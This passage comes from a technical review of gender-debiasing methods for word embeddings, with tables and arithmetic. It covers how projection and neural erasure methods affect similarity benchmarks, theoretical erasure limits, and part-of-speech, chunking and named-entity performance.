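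To fix this, they added a mirror image of each such pair. If a benchmark contains baby–mother, the balanced version also has baby–father, with the same human rating. The number of added pairs is therefore a rough minimum for the number of original pairs with a gendered word, since a pair whose mirror image was already present would presumably need no addition. The table gives these counts and how much each method changed the scores on the original and balanced versions.

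| Benchmark | Original pairs | Pairs added | Hard debiasing, original / balanced | Gender-preserving, original / balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG | 65 | 12 | +0.011 / +0.012 | +0.001 / 0.000 |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | 13 | +0.001 / +0.002 | −0.019 / −0.019 |
| MTurk-771 | 771 | 13 | +0.002 / +0.002 | −0.010 / −0.008 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 44 | +0.003 / +0.002 | −0.008 / −0.009 |
| Rare words | 2,034 | 8 | +0.001 / −0.001 | −0.026 / −0.027 |
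| MEN | 3,000 | 122 | −0.002 / −0.001 | −0.022 / −0.022 |

The additions total 212 pairs across the six benchmarks, or 3% of the original 7,222. RG has the highest share, at 18%, but its scores are the least reliable because it is so small.

Balancing the benchmarks, so that pairs such as baby–mother and baby–father have the same rating, changed the advantage of hard debiasing over the original vectors by no more than 0.002 on any benchmark. The gender-preserving method's losses hardly changed either. Balancing should have favoured hard debiasing, which guarantees that a neutral word is equally close to both members of an equalized pair.

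Moving a few pairs has little effect on a Spearman correlation. If debiasing moved all 44 gendered pairs among SimLex's 999 by 200 places each in the cosine ranking, some up and some down, regardless of whether they had been ranked too high or too low, each move would add an average of 200², or 40,000, to the sum of squared rank differences. The total would rise by 1.76 million, which would lower the correlation by 6 × 1,760,000 / (999 × 998,000), or about 0.01. Even this drastic rearrangement would produce a drop no larger than many of the differences in the table of published scores.

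Kaneko and Bollegala acknowledge that nobody rated the new pairs in the balanced versions. Copying the old rating means assuming that people would find a baby exactly as similar to a father as to a mother, and for some pairs they might not. Collecting new ratings would have been expensive, and they might not have been consistent with the old ones.

The stable scores after hard debiasing are good evidence that it preserves most ordinary similarities. They are much weaker evidence of its effect on words like "mother" and "soldier", because such words contribute so little to the score.

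### Why INLP might raise the scores

Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP for 35 rounds and found higher scores on all four tests they tried. The SimLex-999 score rose from 0.373 to 0.489. On a version of WordSim-353 that separates similarity from relatedness, the similarity score rose from 0.695 to 0.799 and the relatedness score from 0.599 to 0.698. MTurk-771 had the smallest gain, from 0.684 to 0.728. The gains surprised the researchers because a projection can only discard information.

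Discarding information can still make cosine a better measure of word similarity, because cosine gives more weight to directions with larger components, even if they have nothing to do with meaning. In an invented example, one direction encodes how common a word is. Two unrelated rare words each have a component of 0.5 along it, and their cosine is 0.30. A common word and its rare synonym have components of −0.5 and 0.5 and a cosine of 0.25, so they rank below the unrelated pair. Projecting out that direction changes the cosines to 0.07 for the unrelated pair and 0.67 for the synonyms. The information needed to rank the pairs correctly was already in the vectors, but the frequency direction outweighed it.

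Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that many words have a substantial gender component unrelated to human judgements of similarity, and that removing it therefore brings the cosine similarities closer to the human ratings. They did not test this hypothesis.

The later results with R-LACE count against the simplest form of the hypothesis that gender information lowers similarity scores. R-LACE removed nearly all the gender information that a linear classifier could use. If that information had been lowering the SimLex-999 score, the score should have risen, but it fell slightly. The score also hardly changed after a single round of INLP or after hard debiasing. A weaker form of the hypothesis could still hold, in which gender also affects similarities through many small components that these methods leave in place. But a method that removes many directions will also remove much besides gender.

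One candidate is word frequency. Mu and Viswanath examined several embeddings and found that all the vectors in each share a large common part, the average vector, which is between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector. Once this is subtracted, much of the remaining variation is concentrated in about 8 of 300 directions, and the top two largely encode how often a word occurs. In a procedure unrelated to debiasing, Mu and Viswanath subtracted the average and then removed the strongest directions, two for GloVe and three for word2vec. On GloVe, SimLex-999 rose from 0.408 to 0.450 and WordSim-353 from 0.738 to 0.768, though RG fell from 0.770 to 0.744.

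INLP may have removed some of the same directions by accident. Wang and colleagues found that word frequency affects the gender direction. They retrained GloVe on a corpus in which every sentence containing "boy" appeared twice, which made the word more common without changing its contexts. The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its angle to the other gender difference vectors also changed.

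The way Ravfogel and colleagues trained their classifier gives another reason for suspicion. To recognise neutral words, the classifier could use anything that set them apart, including word frequency if strongly gendered words are more or less common than neutral ones.

This explanation is also a hypothesis. Mu and Viswanath's gain on SimLex-999 was 0.041, about a third of INLP's 0.116. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different GloVe vectors, but frequency may explain only part of INLP's gain.

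Researchers could decide between the explanations with a control experiment that removes as many random directions from the same vectors as INLP did, between 35 and 105, and compares the scores. Random removal weakens every direction by the same share on average, so it should add noise to the ranking without improving it. If the scores rose as much anyway, neither gender nor frequency would be the cause. The comparison is worth running because Haghighatkhah and colleagues have already used random projections to help match INLP's overall effect on the embedding space.

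A second control would remove the directions with the most variance. Removing a hundred would probably destroy a lot of meaning, so it would be sensible to try two or three first, as Mu and Viswanath did. The most informative version would run INLP on vectors after removing their average and strongest directions. If INLP then added little, the frequency hypothesis would explain most of the original rise, whereas a further gain of 0.1 would refute it.

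### The smaller rises

The other rises in the table may have a similar source. Half-sibling regression raised seven of the eight scores and lowered the other, MTurk-287, from 0.648 to 0.634. Yang and Feng report an average improvement of 7.3%, but this is an average of relative changes, and half of it comes from SimVerb-3500, a test of verbs on which the score rose from a low 0.204 to 0.264. The average absolute gain is 0.025.

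The method's algebra suggests that it removes more than gender. It predicts each ordinary word from the 446 gendered words by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that holds the coefficients down. Take the principal axes of the gendered words' vectors, and let σ² be the sum of the squared components of those words along one axis. Subtracting the prediction multiplies an ordinary word's component along that axis by

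60 / (σ² + 60)

where 60 is the constant that Yang and Feng chose. An axis with σ² = 540 keeps only a tenth of its size, while one with σ² = 6 keeps 91%. The axes that shrink most are the ones along which gendered words have large components, whether or not men's and women's words differ there. The average vector that Mu and Viswanath found in every embedding would be among them. Half-sibling regression may therefore be doing a milder version of their clean-up.

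Yang and Feng assume that gendered words contain little meaning apart from gender, in which case the prediction in half-sibling regression would capture little else. Ding and colleagues dispute this. Their DeSIP methods subtract only what can be predicted from differences such as he minus she, in which any shared part cancels out. But they then add a second vector, predicted from other words in the vocabulary, which blends each word with related words. That blending might itself raise similarity scores, so the DeSIP methods' higher scores don't show which account of half-sibling regression is right.

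Yang and Feng represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors and compared the cosines between sentences with human ratings of how close they are in meaning. On the 2015 test sets, half-sibling regression raised the average correlation from 0.513 to 0.614, while hard debiasing lowered it slightly, to 0.500. A large gain on sentences would be expected if half-sibling regression removes something that all words have in common. Averaging many vectors blurs their individual meanings but leaves the common part intact, so the common part matters more for sentences than for words. Mu and Viswanath also found gains on sentences, averaging 4% over 21 datasets.

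Kaneko and Bollegala instead credit the dictionary-based method's higher scores to the definitions, which add knowledge that the original vectors lacked. This is plausible, since a definition often names a near-synonym or a broader category, but it does not explain why the WordSim-353 score fell by 0.021 on word2vec while it rose by 0.083 on GloVe. Mu and Viswanath also found much larger gains on GloVe than on word2vec. They measured how evenly each embedding spreads over the available directions, with 1 being perfectly even. GloVe started at 0.065 and word2vec at 0.7, so GloVe had more to gain. The dictionary method's encoder compresses every output into the range from −1 to 1, which could shrink unusually large components as a side effect.

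The analogy scores are consistent with both accounts but fit the second slightly better. An analogy depends on the difference between two vectors, and any component they share cancels out in that difference, so removing it should improve analogy scores less than similarity scores. With the dictionary method, accuracy on the Google analogy questions rose by only 0.5 percentage points on GloVe and fell by 0.3 on word2vec and 1.4 on fastText. Testing an autoencoder trained without the dictionary, like the one in the 2019 paper, would separate the effect of the definitions from that of the network.

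### Similarity scores as a measure of usefulness

Kaneko and Bollegala point out that biased vectors can score well on similarity tests because the human ratings contain stereotypes too. A debiasing method that weakened the link between "sexy" and "girl" would then score lower on MEN, even though it is meant to weaken such links. Their balanced benchmarks reduce this problem but don't remove it, because they keep the stereotyped rating and give the same rating to the gender-swapped pair.

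A method with a higher similarity score has also not necessarily preserved more of the original meaning. Ding and colleagues measured how much information about weddings, service, family and religion survived debiasing. Half-sibling regression kept less than their own method on all four topics, scoring 4.34 against 7.01 for weddings, but it scored higher on SimLex-999, by 0.397 to 0.377. The information measure is their own and may favour their method, but the different rankings show that the two tests measure different things.

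Yang and Feng's results give some reason to doubt that a change in similarity scores predicts a change in the performance of software that uses the vectors. They compared coreference systems, which work out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing, on OntoNotes, a standard collection of texts. The system scored an F1 of 66.5 with the original GloVe vectors and 66.2 with vectors debiased by hard debiasing, the gender-preserving method or half-sibling regression. In the same paper, those three methods changed WordSim-353 scores by +0.001, −0.020 and +0.036 respectively. Some of the coreference figures came from an earlier paper, and a difference of 0.3 may be no more than variation between training runs. Still, half-sibling regression, which raised the similarity score most, gave the coreference system no advantage over the gender-preserving method, which lowered it.

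## How the loss grows as more of the attribute is removed

Removing one direction barely changes similarity scores, but it leaves most of the gender information in the vectors. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied LEACE to GloVe and then trained a small neural network to tell male-leaning words from female-leaning ones. The network was still right 96.3% of the time, because LEACE protects only against linear classifiers. To find out how removing the rest affects performance, researchers have increased the removal in steps and scored the vectors after each one.

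### Removing gender components one by one

The most direct way to remove more of the attribute is to project out more of the directions that separate pairs such as *he* and *she*. Kresin and colleagues removed the leading direction, then the leading two, then three and so on, and measured bias in two ways at each step. The first measure, which they call direct bias, is the average gender component of neutral words. The second, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares two sets of words by how much closer each is to male words than to female words.

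Direct bias was close to zero after the first removal and stayed there. WEAT scores changed more slowly and sometimes went back up. The average distance between a word's old and new positions kept growing, and words tended to keep fewer of their original nearest neighbours. When the researchers removed each direction on its own, the leading one changed the geometry most. The later ones also changed it but had almost no effect on direct bias. The researchers conclude that removing more than one direction mainly damages meaning.

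The measurements don't establish that much. A word with components a₁, a₂ and so on along the removed directions moves a distance of √(a₁² + a₂² + …). Each further removal adds a square to the sum, so the displacement could not have shrunk, whatever the directions encoded. The loss of neighbours is better evidence, but the new neighbours may be as sensible as "loveseat" was for "couch". The plots also rescale every measure, which hides how large the changes were, and the study includes no human similarity ratings.

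### Projections that make the groups look alike

LEACE gives every group the same average vector, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this does not make the vectors independent of the attribute. Suppose that along one axis, male-leaning words lie at −1 and 1 equally often, while female-leaning words all lie at 0. Both groups average 0, but a classifier can still separate them by each word's distance from 0.

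LEOPARD, the method that Saillenfest and Lemberger propose, uses a measure that detects such differences, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It scores the closeness of two vectors as exp(−distance²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and near 0 for distant ones. Then

MMD² = average closeness within group 1 + average closeness within group 2 − 2 × average closeness between the groups

In the example, with σ = 1, the averages are 0.57 among male-leaning words, 1 among female-leaning words and 0.61 between the groups, so MMD² is about 0.35. MMD² is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

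LEOPARD looks for a projection that keeps r of the 300 dimensions and brings this measure as close to zero as possible. The user chooses r. The program then adjusts a matrix U, with 300 rows and r columns, to minimise

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + the sum of MMD² over all pairs of groups

The first term, weighted by γ, keeps UUᵀ close to a true projection, and a final step rounds the result to the nearest projection. A smaller r discards more of each vector, so more of the attribute can be removed.

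This formula has no term for preserving meaning. Only the number of dimensions kept limits the loss, so another projection with the same r might hide gender equally well and preserve similarities better. The projection preserves the distance between two words only if they don't differ along the removed dimensions, although Saillenfest and Lemberger write that it preserves distances between words.

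They also tested a cascaded version of LEOPARD, which first applies a LEACE-style projection that removes two directions to equalise the averages of the male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words. LEOPARD then works on the remaining 298 dimensions. They added the first stage because MMD training does not explicitly equalise the averages, and the standard version had difficulty removing that strong linear signal.

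### The score at each step

The experiment used 21,996 GloVe words, each labelled male-leaning or female-leaning by its component along the gender direction. Recoverability in the table below is the accuracy of a newly trained neural network at predicting these labels, where chance is 50%. The original vectors have 100% recoverability and score 0.70 on WordSim-353.

| Dimensions kept | Standard: recoverability | Standard: WordSim-353 | Cascaded: recoverability | Cascaded: WordSim-353 |
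|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275 | 88.8% | 0.72 | 87.3% | 0.73 |
| 250 | 85.5% | 0.69 | 80.6% | 0.68 |
| 225 | 82.1% | 0.66 | 71.4% | 0.65 |
| 200 | 77.5% | 0.65 | 65.2% | 0.64 |
| 175 | 74.0% | 0.62 | 58.9% | 0.63 |
| 150 | 70.3% | 0.58 | 55.9% | 0.64 |
| 125 | 65.6% | 0.54 | 51.8% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 61.4% | 0.48 | 51.0% | 0.64 |
| 75 | 57.3% | 0.45 | 50.7% | 0.60 |
| 50 | 54.1% | 0.34 | 50.4% | 0.60 |
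| 25 | 51.1% | 0.24 | 50.1% | 0.49 |

With the cascaded version, the loss grows unevenly as more gender is removed. The score drops from 0.73 to 0.65 between 275 and 225 dimensions. It stays almost level from there down to 100 dimensions, while recoverability falls by another 20 percentage points to near chance. Below 100 dimensions the score falls again, to 0.49, although hardly any recoverable gender is left to remove.

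That last drop probably has little to do with gender. Removing 175 random directions would shift the cosine of two unrelated words by about 0.07, and removing 275 would shift it by about 0.19, by the same rough estimate as for INLP. Shifts that large would disturb the ranking of word pairs whatever the removed directions encoded. The published results include no control with random projections, so they don't show how much of the loss comes simply from removing so many directions.

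Beyond the first few steps, the standard version loses more similarity than the cascaded version at every level of removal. It scores 0.45 when recoverability is 57.3%, while the cascaded version scores 0.63 at 58.9%. Near 51%, the standard version scores 0.24 and the cascaded version 0.64. This is probably because the cascaded version removes the difference between the group averages with two well-chosen directions, whereas the standard version has to remove many more. Methods that remove similar amounts of gender information can therefore lose different amounts of similarity.

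### FaRM and KRaM

Two earlier methods use neural networks instead of projections. Both rely on the rate-distortion function, the number of bits needed to record a set of vectors to a given precision. The more spread out the vectors are, the more bits they take.

*Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) proposed FaRM, which trains a network to increase the number of bits needed to encode each gender's words and all words together. Words of the same gender spread out until they no longer form a recognisable group. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) introduced KRaM, which also pushes apart words with the same label but penalises changes in the total number of bits. Without that penalty, the whole space could expand, which may leave the groups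 separable, or collapse, which would hide gender by making all words alike.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi acknowledge that a nonlinear network cannot preserve distances. They cite the Mazur–Ulam theorem, which implies that a map between two such spaces that preserves every distance must be a linear map plus a shift. Such a map would not hide gender, because it would leave the shape of each group unchanged.

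The next table compares the methods. Neighbour overlap takes the half of the vocabulary nearest to each word and measures the share that is still in that half after debiasing. Random vectors would score 0.5.

| Method | Dimensions in the result | Recoverability | Neighbour overlap | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 300 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 298 | 96.3% | 0.94 | 0.69 |
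| FaRM, original results | 247 | 53.9% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| FaRM, rerun in 2025 | 295 | 52.7% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM, original results | 246 | 52.6% | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| KRaM, rerun in 2025 | 289 | 53.7% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Standard LEOPARD | 75 | 57.3% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 125 | 51.8% | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The number of remaining dimensions is a poor guide to how much meaning survives. The FaRM rerun kept 295 dimensions and scored lower than cascaded LEOPARD, which kept 125. Neighbour overlap isn't reliable either. Standard LEOPARD with 75 dimensions has a higher overlap than either version of FaRM or KRaM, yet it has the lowest WordSim-353 score in the table. The overlap measure is probably too coarse to reflect changes among the closest words, because it counts half the vocabulary as neighbours.

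In Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's original experiment, FaRM lowered SimLex-999 from 0.374 to 0.242 and MTurk-771 from 0.684 to 0.456, whereas INLP had raised both scores. The results are comparable because the starting scores were almost the same as in the 2020 INLP experiment. But after INLP, a neural network could still recover gender 86.3% of the time. The INLP vectors had 210 dimensions left, so INLP had removed 90 directions.

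A large loss does not mean that the attribute has been thoroughly removed. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared KRaM with networks trained on various estimates of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. One of these, KNIFE, reduced the recoverability of gender to 50.2%, but it also reduced the WordSim-353 score to 0.10. Another, CLUB, reduced the score to 0.06 even though gender remained 98.1% recoverable. The researchers suspect that the poor results come from training the estimate and the erasing network at the same time.

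### How firm the comparisons are

Saillenfest and Lemberger scored only 196 of the 353 word pairs, so a correlation of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.05. The gap of 0.06 between cascaded LEOPARD and the KRaM rerun could easily be chance if the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, but it would be nearly three standard errors if that correlation is 0.9. The paper gives no figures from which to estimate the correlation between the errors. The gap of 0.18 between standard and cascaded LEOPARD is more than two standard errors even if the errors are independent, and it fits the trend at the neighbouring steps.

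KRaM scored 0.48 in its own paper and 0.58 when rerun for the 2025 version. That difference, which might come from different training settings or word pairs, is larger than the one between the rerun and cascaded LEOPARD. Cascaded LEOPARD may well be the best of the three, but the evidence for that ranking is weak.

How much of the attribute can be recovered also depends on the classifier. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained theirs for at most 20 passes over the data, and a stronger classifier might recover more. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested several nonlinear classifiers on vectors from the contextual model BERT and reported the result from the most accurate one. Even after erasure with the best earlier method in a comparison that included FaRM and KRaM, the classifier predicted gender or race 8 to 12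 points above chance.

### How much must be lost

In 2023, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues called it an open question how much information a method must distort to erase a concept fully. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an answer in bits. Let X be the original vector, A the attribute and Z the erased vector, which a program computes from X alone. Write I for the information that one reveals about another, and H for entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify something. Then

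I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

Perfect erasure makes I(Z; A) zero. The other term cannot exceed H(X | A), the uncertainty about the word that remains once the attribute is known.

In a vocabulary of four equally likely words (king, uncle, queen and aunt), identifying a word takes two bits, one of which is gender. If "king" and "queen" share one vector and "uncle" and "aunt" share another, the vectors carry no information about gender but keep the other bit, which is the most that any perfect erasure can keep. If the 21,996 GloVe words were equally likely and split evenly into three groups, perfect erasure of the group would need to remove only about 1.6 of the 14.4 bits that identify a word.

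The limit can be reached only if each word has an equally likely counterpart in every other group. If one group has three words and the other has two, no such pairing exists, and erasure must remove more information. The theorem also covers partial erasure, where every bit kept beyond the limit reveals at least one bit about the attribute.

However, this limit applies to information, not cosine similarity. A program could equally well pair "king" with "aunt" and "uncle" with "queen", which would keep the same one bit, but the shared vectors would no longer correspond to royalty and family. The theorem therefore sets no minimum loss on WordSim-353. In a test on GloVe, the paper's own method hid gender better than INLP, LEACE, FaRM or KRaM and kept about as much information as FaRM and KRaM. But the researchers measured the information kept by how well a network could reconstruct the original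 vectors, not by human ratings.

Perfect erasure is also a stricter standard than near-chance recoverability, which means only that a classifier trained on some words cannot predict the gender of others. A vector that identifies the word "queen" reveals its gender to anyone who knows the word, which is why "king" and "queen" had to share a vector in the example. *TEMPER* (2026) makes the same argument about face recognition, where removing an attribute that is fixed for each person must make it harder to verify who someone is.

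Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, describe a network that would reach the limit under ideal conditions. An encoder produces the erased vector, and a decoder reconstructs the original from that vector and the attribute label. They prove that if the reconstruction is exact and the erased vector is independent of the attribute, the erased vector keeps everything except the attribute.

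The proof assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of the attribute, which is not true of word embeddings. If words about nursing tend to be labelled female, knowing that a word concerns nursing helps to predict its label, so no method can both keep the topic in full and hide the label completely. Simai and colleagues found in a simulation that slight violations of the assumption caused only slight losses, but they did not test static embeddings.

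Part of the loss under existing methods is avoidable, at least for contextual models. On BERT vectors of biographies, when gender could be predicted only at close to chance accuracy, the new network kept about 74% accuracy at predicting occupations, compared with 56% for Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues. Neither method used occupation labels in this comparison. Akbari and colleagues had found that erasure caused a smaller loss with vectors from more capable language models, and a larger one when they skewed the training sample so that race and sentiment were correlated. They suggest that the loss reflects associations a particular model has learned, which may not exist in the world.

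## Part-of-speech tagging, chunking and named-entity recognition

The losses described so far are changes in the vectors or in how they rank pairs of words. In *Evaluating Word Embeddings Using a Representative Suite of Practical Tasks*, Nayak, Angeli and Manning (2016) noted that researchers usually judged new embeddings by simple similarity benchmarks, and proposed testing them in programs that do common language tasks. Four later studies of debiasing did this with part-of-speech tagging, chunking and named-entity recognition. All four tested hard debiasing, but their reported tagging losses range from zero to almost 0.08 F1, partly because the researchers connected the new vectors to the tagger in different ways.

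### Three kinds of label

The three tasks attach different labels to the same words. An invented sentence shows all of them:

| Word | Part of speech | Phrase | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | proper noun | noun phrase begins | person begins |
| Clark | proper noun | noun phrase continues | person continues |
| said | past-tense verb | verb phrase begins | – |
| she | personal pronoun | noun phrase begins | – |
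| would | modal verb | verb phrase begins | – |
| visit | verb, base form | verb phrase continues | – |
| Boston | proper noun | noun phrase begins | place begins |

Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Chunking divides the sentence into short phrases, and named-entity recognition finds names and sorts them into people, places, organisations and others. A program for any of these tasks takes the vectors of the whole sentence as input, so it can use the surrounding words to decide, for example, whether "visit" is a verb or a noun. All four studies followed the CoNLL-2003 shared task, a competition that supplied news text with all three kinds of label.

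### Swapping the vectors or retraining the tagger

In the swap design, researchers train a tagger on the original vectors, freeze it, then replace the vectors with debiased ones. In the retraining design, they train a second tagger from scratch on the debiased vectors and compare the two taggers.

A simple tagger shows why the results differ. Suppose it scores each tag as u·v, where v is the word's vector and u holds the weights learned for that tag, and picks the highest-scoring tag. If debiasing projects out the gender direction g, each score falls by a(u·g), where a is the word's component along g. Say "nurse" has a component of 0.25 and scores 1.00 as a noun and 0.97 as a verb. If the noun weights have a component of 0.2 along g and the verb weights have none, the noun score drops by 0.05 to 0.95, and the tagger labels "nurse" a verb. A retrained tagger would probably recover, because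 it can put more weight on other parts of the vector or on the preceding word, such as "the".

Some changes to the vectors hurt a frozen tagger without removing any information. If a method shuffled the 300 entries of every vector into the same new order, every cosine would stay the same, and a retrained tagger would do as well as before. But the frozen tagger would fail badly because its weights would be applied to the wrong entries.

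A loss after swapping therefore combines lost information with a mismatch between the new vectors and the old tagger. A loss after retraining is a better measure of lost information, but an imperfect one, because two training runs on identical vectors can give slightly different scores, and a tagger that adjusts the vectors during training may restore some of what debiasing removed. Kaneko and Bollegala's claim that debiased vectors can serve as a drop-in replacement is about swapping. Retraining matters more to someone building a new system.

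### The 2019 experiment with gender, race and religion

Manzini, Yao Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended hard and soft debiasing to attributes with more than two groups. Their method replaces the word pairs used in the 2016 method, such as "he" and "she", with sets containing one word for each group. It subtracts each set's average vector from the vectors of its words, then finds the directions that account for most of the remaining variation.

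They trained word2vec on Reddit posts and used both designs. They scored only the test sentences that contain at least one word altered by debiasing. This was sensible because unaffected sentences would dilute any change, but it makes the losses larger than they would be over the whole test set. For example, if a fifth of the sentences contained an altered word, a drop of 0.03 in those sentences would be a drop of roughly 0.006 overall.

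The table gives the change in tagging F1 for two of the combinations.

| Attribute | Hard debiasing, vectors swapped | Soft debiasing, tagger retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.0098 | +0.0018 |
| Race | −0.0117 | −0.0012 |
| Religion | −0.0345 | −0.0098 |

The two columns differ in method and design, so the smaller losses on the right could come from either. Religion has the largest loss in both columns, possibly because words for religious groups differ in grammar. "Jew" is a noun, while "Christian" can be a noun, an adjective or a first name. If the method equalizes such words, it averages away grammatical differences that a tagger uses.

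However, the printed table contains an error. In the religion columns for named entities and chunking, the original F1 plus the reported gain exceeds 1, which is impossible. The paper's record in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the field's main conferences, lists no correction by Manzini and colleagues. The guide to the code, *Debiasing Multiclass Word Embeddings*, on Thomas Manzini's GitHub account (TManzini), doesn't mention one either.

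The same guide names the notebook that produces the tagging results and links to the original vectors and their debiased versions, so readers can rerun the tests. The researchers trained five embeddings, but the paper's table gives results from only the first. Running the notebook on all five would show how much the scores vary between embeddings.

Until someone does that, the gains for entities and chunking aren't sound evidence that debiasing helps. The tagging figures don't exceed any such limit, but the same code presumably produced them. They are reasonable evidence that tagging didn't collapse, but weak evidence for a loss as small as 0.01. Manzini and colleagues treat many of the changes as statistically doubtful.

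### Several attributes at once

Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, used the same Reddit corpus and tasks, but wanted to reduce gender, race and religious bias together. Their method, JoSEC, finds the main directions for each attribute separately, then finds the single direction closest to all three sets and removes it by hard debiasing. They compared it with four alternatives. One applies hard debiasing to each attribute in turn, and another builds its direction from first names typical of six groups, such as African American women and Mexican American men. The third adds the directions for the separate attributes, and the fourth averages them.

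When the researchers replaced the original word vectors with debiased ones, F1 for named-entity recognition, initially 0.96, fell by 0.02 with JoSEC and by 0.01 with each alternative. Tagging and chunking scores stayed the same or rose by 0.01. After retraining, named-entity F1 fell by at most 0.01. Results are averages of five repetitions, and the differences were not statistically significant in t-tests.

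An insignificant result from five repetitions does not show that the vectors are equally good. If the test compared two groups of five runs, a difference would have to exceed about 1.5 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. A drop of 0.02 would then be insignificant only if the standard deviation between runs were at least about 0.014. That much variation could also produce the 2019 losses for gender and race by chance.

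The 2022 tables also contain impossible values. In the retraining experiment, the original tagging F1 is 1.00 to two decimal places, which requires a recall of at least 0.99. Recall could therefore rise by no more than 0.01, but the table shows a rise of 0.03 after sequential hard debiasing. Cheng and colleagues followed the 2019 procedure, so both studies may share a scoring fault.

The two studies also differ on which task is harder. In 2019, named-entity recognition scored close to 1, while tagging scored lower and fell after debiasing. In 2022, the reverse was true. The 2022 pattern is more plausible, because finding and classifying names is usually harder than tagging parts of speech. Perhaps one of the tables has its column labels swapped, though only a rerun could settle this. If the 2019 labels are swapped, the drop of 0.0345 for religion is in named-entity recognition, not tagging.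 That would make some sense, since the CoNLL-2003 entity labels include a category for words like "Christian" and "Muslim".

### Both designs side by side on GloVe

Ding and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of swapping and retraining. They tested their two DeSIP methods and four older ones on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. The table shows the changes in F1.

| Method | Tagging, swapped | Tagging, retrained | Chunking, swapped | Chunking, retrained | Entities, swapped | Entities, retrained |
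|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | −0.0776 | −0.0194 | −0.0653 | −0.0106 | −0.0118 | −0.0050 |
| Gender-preserving | −0.1021 | −0.0071 | −0.0702 | −0.0069 | −0.0353 | −0.0013 |
| GN-GloVe | −0.0987 | −0.0027 | −0.0702 | 0.0000 | −0.0294 | −0.0011 |
| Half-sibling regression | −0.0666 | −0.0055 | −0.0377 | +0.0002 | −0.0055 | −0.0017 |
| P-DeSIP | −0.0133 | −0.0018 | −0.0108 | −0.0005 | −0.0014 | +0.0002 |
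| U-DeSIP | −0.0107 | −0.0010 | −0.0110 | +0.0032 | −0.0007 | +0.0005 |

Retraining the taggers on the debiased embeddings recovered more than half of the loss in every case, so most of the loss from swapping embeddings came from a mismatch between the tagger and the new vectors. This was clearest for the gender-preserving method, where retraining recovered 93% of the tagging loss. Its autoencoder rebuilds every vector, and a frozen tagger cannot adjust to that change.

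Hard debiasing has the largest loss on all three tasks after retraining. This is surprising, because it hardly changed the similarity scores of the same kind of vectors, while the gender-preserving method lowered most of them. The difference may have more to do with vector length than with gender. Hard debiasing rescales vectors to length 1, which doesn't affect similarity scores, but a tagger uses the raw numbers and may rely on length. Rescaling would also disrupt a frozen tagger trained on longer vectors. Rescaling the original GloVe vectors to length 1 without debiasing them, and testing them in both designs, would isolate the effect of length, but Ding and colleagues report no such control.

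A frozen tagger lost only about 0.1 when given GN-GloVe, which is surprising because GN-GloVe was trained from scratch. The entries of two separately trained embeddings need not correspond, much as in the shuffling example, so one might expect the tagger to fail completely. Perhaps both embeddings started training from the same random numbers, which could have kept their entries roughly aligned.

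The paper's precision and recall figures also need careful interpretation. When swapped, the gender-preserving vectors lowered tagging precision by 0.191 and recall by 0.207, but F1 by only 0.102. If a single precision and recall both fall by at least 0.19, their harmonic mean must fall by at least 0.19 too. The figures can still be correct if they are averages over many tags, with tags weighted differently for F1 than for precision and recall. In that case, the size of a loss depends on the weighting. The large drops in recall could come mostly from rare tags, which count for little when every word has equal weight.

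None of these results has an error bar. The gap of more than 0.06 on tagging between hard debiasing and the DeSIP methods under swapping is probably too large to be noise. The retrained tagging scores of the other five methods differ by only 0.006, which is too little to rank them with confidence.

### A study that reports the spread

Shin, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, report standard deviations. Their method also uses an autoencoder, but it divides each word's 300-entry code into 295 entries for meaning and 5 for gender. One part of the network learns to predict the gender entries from the other 295, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. For each neutral word, the method then produces a counterfactual version with the opposite gender. If a classifier rates the original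 as 0.8 male, the counterfactual should rate 0.2. The debiased vector is the midpoint between the two.

The losses below are in per cent, with standard deviations. The last row shows the version of the new method that did best on tagging.

| Method | Tagging F1 | Chunking F1 | Entities F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | −0.657 ± 0.437 | −0.007 ± 0.001 | −0.004 ± 0.001 |
| GN-GloVe | −0.594 ± 0.367 | −0.003 ± 0.001 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
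| Gender-preserving | −2.911 ± 1.664 | −2.058 ± 0.555 | −1.611 ± 0.542 |
| Autoencoder without gender penalties | −2.862 ± 1.632 | −2.108 ± 0.558 | −1.669 ± 0.547 |
| Counterfactual, kernel version | −0.123 ± 0.135 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

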